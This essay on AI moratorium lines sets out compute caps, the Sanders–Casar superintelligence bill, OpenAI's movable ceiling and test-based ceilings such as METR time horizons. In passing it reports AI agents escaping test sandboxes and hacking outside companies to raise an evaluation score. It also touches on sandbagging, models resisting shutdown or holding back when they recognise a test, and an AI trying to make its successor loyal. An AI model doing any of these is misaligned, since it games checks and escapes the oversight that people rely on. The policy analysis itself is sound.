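# Where to draw the line for an AI development moratorium: capability ceilings, speed limits, and caps on AI research

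## What a moratorium line has to do

A moratorium on AI development, which most people call a pause, forbids development past a stated line for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A slowdown, or pacing, lets development continue more slowly than it otherwise would. Both apply to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and don't restrict most other AI software.

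The case for either one is that it gives safety research more time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this in his own name, argues that this research needs time at every stage of AI development, and that a civilization without enough of it will at some stage build a system it does not survive. He also lists possible downsides of restraint: later benefits, more concentrated power over AI, ground lost to authoritarian states, and an overhang, meaning that chips and methods improve during a restriction and AI capabilities can jump when it ends. People weigh these downsides very differently, but anyone who wants a rule, strict or mild, has to say what it forbids. The best-known public appeals have mostly not done so.

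A moratorium could use any of six kinds of line: a ceiling on what a system can do, a cap on the computation used to train it, a limit on how fast capability may grow, a cap on the computation spent on AI research, a delay before a new model may help build its successors, or a limit on assessed risk. These apply at different stages of a model's development, so it helps to know how companies make one.

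### How a frontier model is made

Compute means the computation used to train or run AI, and also the chips that supply it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

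The work then goes roughly like this:

1. Experiments. Researchers try out methods on small training runs, write code and generate data. A cap on research compute acts here, and on everything else that counts as AI R&D, the work of making AI more capable.
2. Pretraining. The model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset and picks up its basic abilities. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. A cap on training compute acts here, and developers can work out the FLOP of a run before they start it.
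3. Further training. Developers train the model on good answers and reward it for succeeding at tasks such as coding. Ceilings and speed limits based on test results start to act around this point. Testers can try half-finished versions, but they need some working model to test.
4. Internal use. The company's own staff put the model to work, often before the public has heard of it, and one of its jobs is research towards the next model. A waiting period acts here, such as the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026.
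5. Release. Customers get access. Elon Musk's preferred form of restraint sits at this step: according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

A limit on assessed risk covers all five steps, since the assessors have to judge the company's whole operation.

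Inference is running a trained model. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the company's own work and now feeds back into research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that in November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If this feedback loop closes completely, so that AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own, the result is recursive self-improvement. A rule that applies only when a model is released does not restrict the internal inference behind this process.

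It would also have done nothing about the incident that public debate has treated as the worst of 2026, which involved unreleased models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

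### Stopping, slowing and reviewing

People use "slowing down AI" to mean several things. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* distinguishes between a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort away from riskier work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A company could shift its effort away from riskier work without doing less work overall.

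The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a narrower definition. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, pacing means moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. The group's proposals also show that a pause and a slowdown can be the same rule with a different number in it. If companies must spend 100% of their compute on serving customers, they have none left for frontier training, and that is a pause. If they must spend 70% on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, they keep 5% for making models more capable, and that is a slowdown. (Even the 100% version leaks a little. Companies could generate training data ahead of time, and human researchers would go on making inference cheaper.)

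Lines also differ in what happens to a company that reaches them. A prohibition requires the company to stop, while a review trigger lets it continue after a step such as running tests, showing its safeguards or obtaining permission. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes a 2025 appeal for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal of November 2026 that is closer to a trigger, because developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation is similar, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises it as a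 power to block a model's training or use when its capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

How exact the line has to be depends on whether crossing it triggers a review or a prohibition. A crude measure will often do for a review, because a false alarm only leads to some weeks of unnecessary testing. A prohibition needs a more exact line, because a false alarm stops a legitimate project. But a review trigger is worth very little unless the reviewer has the power to refuse a project and is willing to use it.

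### From "whether" to "what"

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that made the idea of a pause famous. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

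The pause letter does not define "more powerful". A lab could have trained a model on less compute than GPT-4 but with better data, found it stronger at programming and weaker at law, and had no way to tell whether it had broken the pause. A limit on the growth of compute would have been measurable, and the signers knew of the idea. They quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and wrote that they agreed and that the point had come, but they did not ask for that limit. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the moratorium calls of that time were also not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

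Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, objects to the timing of the 2023 letter. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI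 development", but did not specify when to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and that the signatories disagree among themselves. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that at some point AI might speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it.

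The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, divides the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, automating it would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first, though with much uncertainty, and considers the other two plausible but hard to measure. It also calls the word "pacing" vague, which seems fair. That vagueness made it possible for more than a thousand people with very different views to sign the letter.

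The employees' main argument was that no company or country can reasonably slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy. In his toy example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes to superintelligence, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to get there first if the rival is going to rush, but if it holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. So each side has reason to hold back as long as it believes the other is doing so. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the risk at all. If he is right, a large part of a moratorium line's purpose is to give rivals a definite limit that they can see each other keeping, which "more powerful than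 GPT-4" could never have done.

Through the autumn the debate moved on to what to limit. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace the frontier together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Later that month Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most advanced models to work on safety. On 30 November the heads of both companies proposed different limits. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included among its five principles a limit on a process, in the form of a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limiting the product, specifically how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

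By the end of 2026, the camps are clearly distinct. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Amodei and Altman want pacing, and Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump wants neither a ban nor pacing, because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

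### Five tests for a line

A moratorium line has to track the danger. A system is dangerous because of what it can do, what it tends to do and how badly people guard it. Most proposed lines measure something else that usually rises with these. The AI Futures Project calls its own compute and capability rules "imperfect proxies" for risk. It gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it. Slowing down would probably help, but the company needs to withdraw the model, and a rule about pace does not require that.

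A line also has to be measurable before the danger exists. The size of a planned training run in FLOP is known in advance, but a model has to exist before it can be tested, and by then the company may already be using it. The Hugging Face case is worse, because the agents broke out during the test. The AI Futures Project argues that risks that allow no second try have to be assessed in advance, because an assessment after the event is useless.

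A moratorium line also has to be hard to game. A company can train a model to do badly on the relevant test, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of it. A company can also move the forbidden activity elsewhere, for instance by paying an outside firm to generate training data. Written assessments may be the easiest to game. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. This is a problem because a limit on assessed risk tracks danger more directly than any other line.

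Whether a line keeps its meaning over time depends largely on algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute halves every year, a cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP would after three years allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A line can also come to cover more than it did at first. "More powerful than GPT-4" set the line at the frontier in March 2023, but by late 2026 it would cover every frontier model in use. A rule that refers to a model's age avoids both problems, but it lets the permitted level rise every month.

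A line can also be judged by how much harmless activity it stops. IFP wants any measure to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and not to slow the spread of existing AI. A ban on AI data centers, which some politicians have proposed, does badly by that standard because it would slow every other use of the chips along with risky research. Shifting compute from internal research to customers does much better, and might speed up applied work of the kind that produced AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Safety research is harder to spare. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could separate them. It would instead have companies publish the exempted research, so that their competitors also get any capability gains.

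## Capability ceilings defined in words

A capability ceiling is a fixed level of ability that no AI system may exceed. The most direct way to set one is to describe that level in a law and forbid anyone to build past it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to do this with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

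Both versions of the bill are still in committee. It faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats then won both chambers in November, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and one of the bill's original backers wants it at the top of the party's agenda. The bill would normally need the signature of Donald Trump, who told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

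### The definition, and how it changed

The bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. What the bill covers depends almost entirely on the definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors have published two.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to take power away from humanity, for instance by "undermining the U.S. government". By 23 September the wording was narrower. In the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI has to exceed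 human performance, not just match it, across "most domains". The alternative test is now whether the AI could destroy or disempower humanity, and the word "undermining" no longer appears.

These edits move the line a long way. The early wording probably bans an AI that is as good as people at law, programming, translation and accounting, but no better, while the later wording does not. Matching people is roughly what companies mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several of them openly aim for, while superintelligence usually means something beyond that, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) points out. So the early summary described a ban on AGI without calling it that.

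The early summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. Without such wording, a company could train a forbidden model, switch off one ability, such as long-term memory, and sell the model as legal. But the wording also makes a model's legal status depend on what other people have worked out how to do with it. If somebody publishes an easy way to make an existing model work alone for weeks, that model may legally become superintelligent, even though its developer has changed nothing and thousands of customers already use it. The definition in the release of 23 September omits this wording, which makes the developer's position more predictable but again allows a company to sell a forbidden model with one ability switched off.

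Casar has also described superintelligence in a third way, in an interview excerpt in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. A system that outperformed everyone at everything but could always be turned off would be legal under that description and illegal under his bill. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July escaped control for a while, but that doesn't show whether they exceeded people across most domains.

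### Precursors, and AI that builds AI

The bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said in the release that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement.

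A list like this is easier to apply than a comparison with human intelligence, because testers can look for each ability separately, and it should trigger the ban earlier. But some items are very broad. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive humans, and a coding model with access to the right files can modify the software that runs it. The sponsors claim in their own release that AI models can already create never-before-seen viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the ban would cover existing models from the day it took effect, unless the law set a minimum level for each ability.

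"Instead of humans" is also hard to define. Suppose AI writes all the code for a new model and runs the experiments, while three employees choose between the research plans it proposes. The company will argue that people developed the model with AI's help.

Some abilities might call for repair instead of a ban. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying that the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". In the early summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities, and would supervise the destruction only of superintelligent systems. The difference matters a good deal to a developer whose otherwise ordinary model resists shutdown in a test.

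### The pause and the penalties

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause the development of "advanced" AI. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard, and the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches 10^25 operations at about 170 billion parameters. The bill uses a compute threshold because a regulator can apply it without judging how intelligent a system is. The section on training compute considers whether 10^25 is a sensible number.

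During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Taken literally, this ban would stop a company from retraining a released model that had begun to help with cyberattacks, so the law would need an exception for repairs.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and signing weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The bill thus combines a prohibition defined in words with a compute threshold that triggers review.

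Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to build a superintelligence, but they would have to show that what the company built met the definition.

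### Other wordings

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets the line much higher. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and few people would say that any model in use in 2026 can do this. The prohibition it calls for could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban has no such condition and only another act of Congress could lift it. Loose wording matters less in the statement because it is a petition and carries no criminal penalties.

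Another Senate bill, S. 2938, adds a requirement for autonomy. Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, describes the bill's definition as covering AI capable of long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Including autonomy is sensible because a brilliant system that only answers one question at a time is less likely to escape human control. But it also lets developers avoid the definition by building a system without autonomy, which they can often add later with ordinary software. S. 2938 sets the threshold for "advanced" systems at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the House bill.

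*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. British judges, too, would need some definition of "superintelligent".

In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a bill that avoids this problem. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026) would pause construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A court can recognise a data center, but the ban would also affect all the harmless uses of the chips.

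### Would a 2026 model already break the law?

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor working from the early definition could cite that remark as evidence, because if AGI means AI that equals human reasoning, Brockman came close to saying that his product matched people across a broad range of domains.

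Under the early wording the prosecutor would have a decent case. A frontier model of September 2026 can translate, summarise contracts, write software and explain tax rules at least as well as an ordinary adult, and that is arguably a broad range already. Under the later wording the case is much weaker, but a court could not simply dismiss it. It would first have to settle several things that the published definitions leave open:

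- Which humans to compare with. A model may beat an ordinary adult at medical diagnosis, tie with a family doctor and lose to the best specialist in the country.
- How to count domains. Suppose an expert witness lists ten domains and the model exceeds people in six, which is "most". The other side's expert then says that four of those six are really all mathematics and programming, and merges them into one. The model now exceeds people in three domains out of seven.
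- What conditions to allow. The answer may change if the model can use a web browser, make a hundred attempts or run as a thousand copies at once.
- How reliable the model has to be. It might do nine jobs out of ten better than a professional and ruin the tenth in a way that no professional would.

Benchmark scores would help with some of this, but only after the court had decided what they should measure. The word "superintelligence" does not help either. Trump has announced that US government documents will say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the official American term may soon include even simple AI systems such as spam filters.

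American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. They can also resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. So vague wording could easily make the ban narrower than its sponsors intend, though companies worry that it would make the ban broader.

Supporters can fairly answer that criminal law is full of vague words. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, has made it a crime since 1890 to make a contract "in restraint of trade", and judges worked out what that means over many decades, using cases in which somebody had already restrained trade. If the fears behind the ban are right, courts may not get a second case in which to refine the definition.

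### Why nobody can safely test for disempowerment

The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, avoids the problem of counting domains but has a worse one. The only complete test is to let the system try, and if it succeeded, it would cause the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

Testers would have to test parts of the ability instead. They could check in simulation whether a model can break into a well-defended network, manipulate officials, design a pathogen or copy itself to other machines. A model that passes all these tests may still be unable to combine the skills into a plan that works in the real world, and a failure may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions or that the model recognised the simulation and held back. Even partial tests carry some danger. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity evaluation,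 and MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from environments run by outside evaluators and got into the real systems of three organisations.

A model's ability to disempower humanity also depends on how many copies of it are running, how well banks and power companies guard their networks, and what other AI systems are available for defence. A model might be harmless one year and dangerous the next because someone has run it on ten times as many chips. A developer cannot determine all this before a training run, and a jury would probably struggle to do so afterwards.

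Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control, but nuclear inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and don't need to find out whether a bomb would destroy a city. AI has no equivalent material, and compute is the nearest thing to it. The bill's list of precursors and its 10^25 threshold can partly serve the same purpose as uranium, since both give inspectors something to look for before anyone has built what the law describes.

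### OpenAI's movable limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's statement of 30 November instead assumes that companies will build superintelligence and that the issue is how far it should surpass people. The press accurately described it as a proposal for flexible limits, but that description conflates two ideas.

One proposal defines the ceiling relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The ceiling could rise as confidence in safety methods increases and as people become more capable, for example through better education or equipment. OpenAI sets no numerical limit and leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the ceiling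 "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot.

The other, more concrete idea is the series of capability thresholds mentioned in the previous section, which would sit below that ceiling. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring has to improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

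To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations, and it has decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

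Perplexity is an odd measure for a ceiling defined relative to people. People's jobs don't involve guessing the next token, and language models have been better at it than people for years. Perplexity can rank models, and the thresholds may work as steps between them, but it does not measure how far any model is above a human, so the ceiling still lacks a unit.

For enforcement, the Sanders–Casar bill relies on prosecutors, while Altman and Brockman propose common standards among developers, which they admit will take some judgment to interpret. They also have a commercial reason to want rivals to follow the same rules, since they say OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

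### For and against a worded ceiling

The best argument for a ceiling in words is that it forbids the thing people are afraid of. A compute cap also stops large training runs that are harmless, and it allows small ones that better methods have made dangerous. A ban on superintelligence applies however someone builds it, whether in one enormous training run, on rented chips scattered over ten countries or by linking a thousand weaker models. A company can't get round it by splitting the work up. It also ages slowly, because human ability changes much less from year to year than the price of compute. (It does not stand completely still. If people routinely think with AI's help, a court will have to decide whether "human" performance includes that help.)

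Ordinary people can understand a capability ceiling defined in words, and so can diplomats, who would need a sentence that two rival governments could sign. The idea has supporters inside AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, backed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the worry, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

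Congress could probably fix the vagueness by leaving the wording broad and having the new department, with its board of scientific advisers, publish a list of domains, human baselines and testing conditions. Developers would then know how their systems would be judged. But in practice the line would be a set of tests, with all the weaknesses of tests. The statute's words would mainly guide the regulator and provide a basis for stopping a system that passes the tests but is plainly dangerous.

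Late detection is harder to fix. By the time there is a model to test, the company has already committed the offence of developing it. The bill would have the department supervise the system's destruction. This works if the system stays where it is, but the definition includes any AI capable of disempowering humanity, and such an AI might well be able to copy itself elsewhere before the inspectors arrive.

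Supporters can reply that the precursor list and the plans companies must submit would stop most projects long before that, and that the threat of 20 years in prison gives executives a strong reason to stay well away from a vaguely defined limit. This reply has some merit, and some vagueness may even strengthen the deterrent. But the threat works only on people who suspect they are close to the limit. A company that sincerely expects superintelligence to be five years away is not consciously ignoring a risk, and it will go ahead with the next training run.

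## Capability ceilings set by test results

A law could name a test and prohibit building any system that scores above a set number on it. Regulators would not have to turn a phrase like "exceeds human performance" into a list of tests. Developers would know the limit, and courts would not have to decide what intelligence means.

The two best-known general measures of AI capability both use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

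σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

It gives 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.98 at x = 4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

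score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all of them at once. No model has to take every benchmark. If two models have no test in common, others that share tests with both can link them.

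The fit does not determine a zero point or a unit. For example, adding 5 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A ceiling of 155 would allow a model to exceed GPT-5 by a quarter of the gap between those two models.

The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators use something like the ECI, perhaps with more weight on risky abilities such as automating AI R&D. The extra weight is probably necessary because a single number captures only overall capability, and Ho and colleagues admit that models also differ in which tasks they do well. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. A company could build a system that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else, and that system might score well below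 an ECI ceiling.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit. The evaluators give a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compare its success with how long the tasks take skilled people. They mostly get those times by paying professionals to do the tasks and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR (2026) then fits this curve separately for each model:

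probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how fast success drops as tasks get longer. The remaining parameter, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t = h, the formula gives exactly one half. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon works out at about 70 minutes. A law that limited a model's "time horizon" without stating the success rate would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of about ten.

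People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and the AI is usually several times faster. The person is somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, because an employee who knows the code would be quicker. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. Success varies among tasks near the horizon, so a model does not have an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

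The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon from their own capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Their conversion gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR's figure is 2 hours 17 minutes. A regulator could therefore translate a ceiling from one scale to the other, but not precisely enough to justify a prison sentence for exceeding it.

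### Is Claude Mythos Preview over the line?

If a law banned any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, it would be hard to tell whether the ban covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

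Whether Mythos Preview is legal depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the model's horizon is over 16 hours, the model is legal, because the true horizon could easily be 10 hours, but if Anthropic must show that the horizon is under the limit, the model is illegal, because it could just as well be 40. A court might also ask which is more likely. Assuming the interval is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, its midpoint is about 22 hours and the chance that the horizon is over 16 hours is about 74%. That might be enough to win a civil case, but it would fall far short of the standard for a criminal conviction. The calculation also relies on the part of the scale that METR tells people not to trust.

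Even the interval leaves some things out. It mainly reflects the choice of tasks, which METR considers the biggest source of uncertainty, and takes the method itself for granted. METR tried out other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6, with these results:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
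| Correct for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct the times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these lie inside the published interval for Opus 4.6, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. The article quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March 2026, METR also found a mistake in its own calculation, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Under a legal ceiling, such a correction could make a banned model legal.

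In the second row of the table, a hypothetical Opus 4.6 that never fails a short task has a measured horizon three hours shorter than the real model's, even though it is the better model. When a model occasionally fails a short task, the fitted curve slopes more gently and falls to 50% at a longer task length, where METR has few tasks to correct the estimate. So a company slightly over a 10-hour ceiling might get back under it by fixing its model's errors on short tasks.

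The curve can also understate what a model can do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but got a horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The post criticizes drawing very large conclusions from just 14 tasks.

### Tests run out

METR's warning about 16 hours comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less. No task in the later suite takes more than 30 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, evaluators can tell that it is better than the last one but not by how much.

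Under the ECI formula, scores level off quickly once a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, a model four units above scores 98%, and a model six units above scores 99.8%. The three models are evenly spaced in capability, but the 
last two scores differ by less than two points, a gap that a few faulty questions can hide.

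FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went through the whole curve in about 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the best score at the launch in July 2025 as about 5%, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as 97.6%. A ceiling of 50% would have looked remote when Epoch published the test. (The two scores are not on quite the same problems, since Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 and cut it from 50 problems to 43. A law would have to say which edition it means.)

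Testers can write harder tests, and METR has done so. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results were much weaker on work that needs judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

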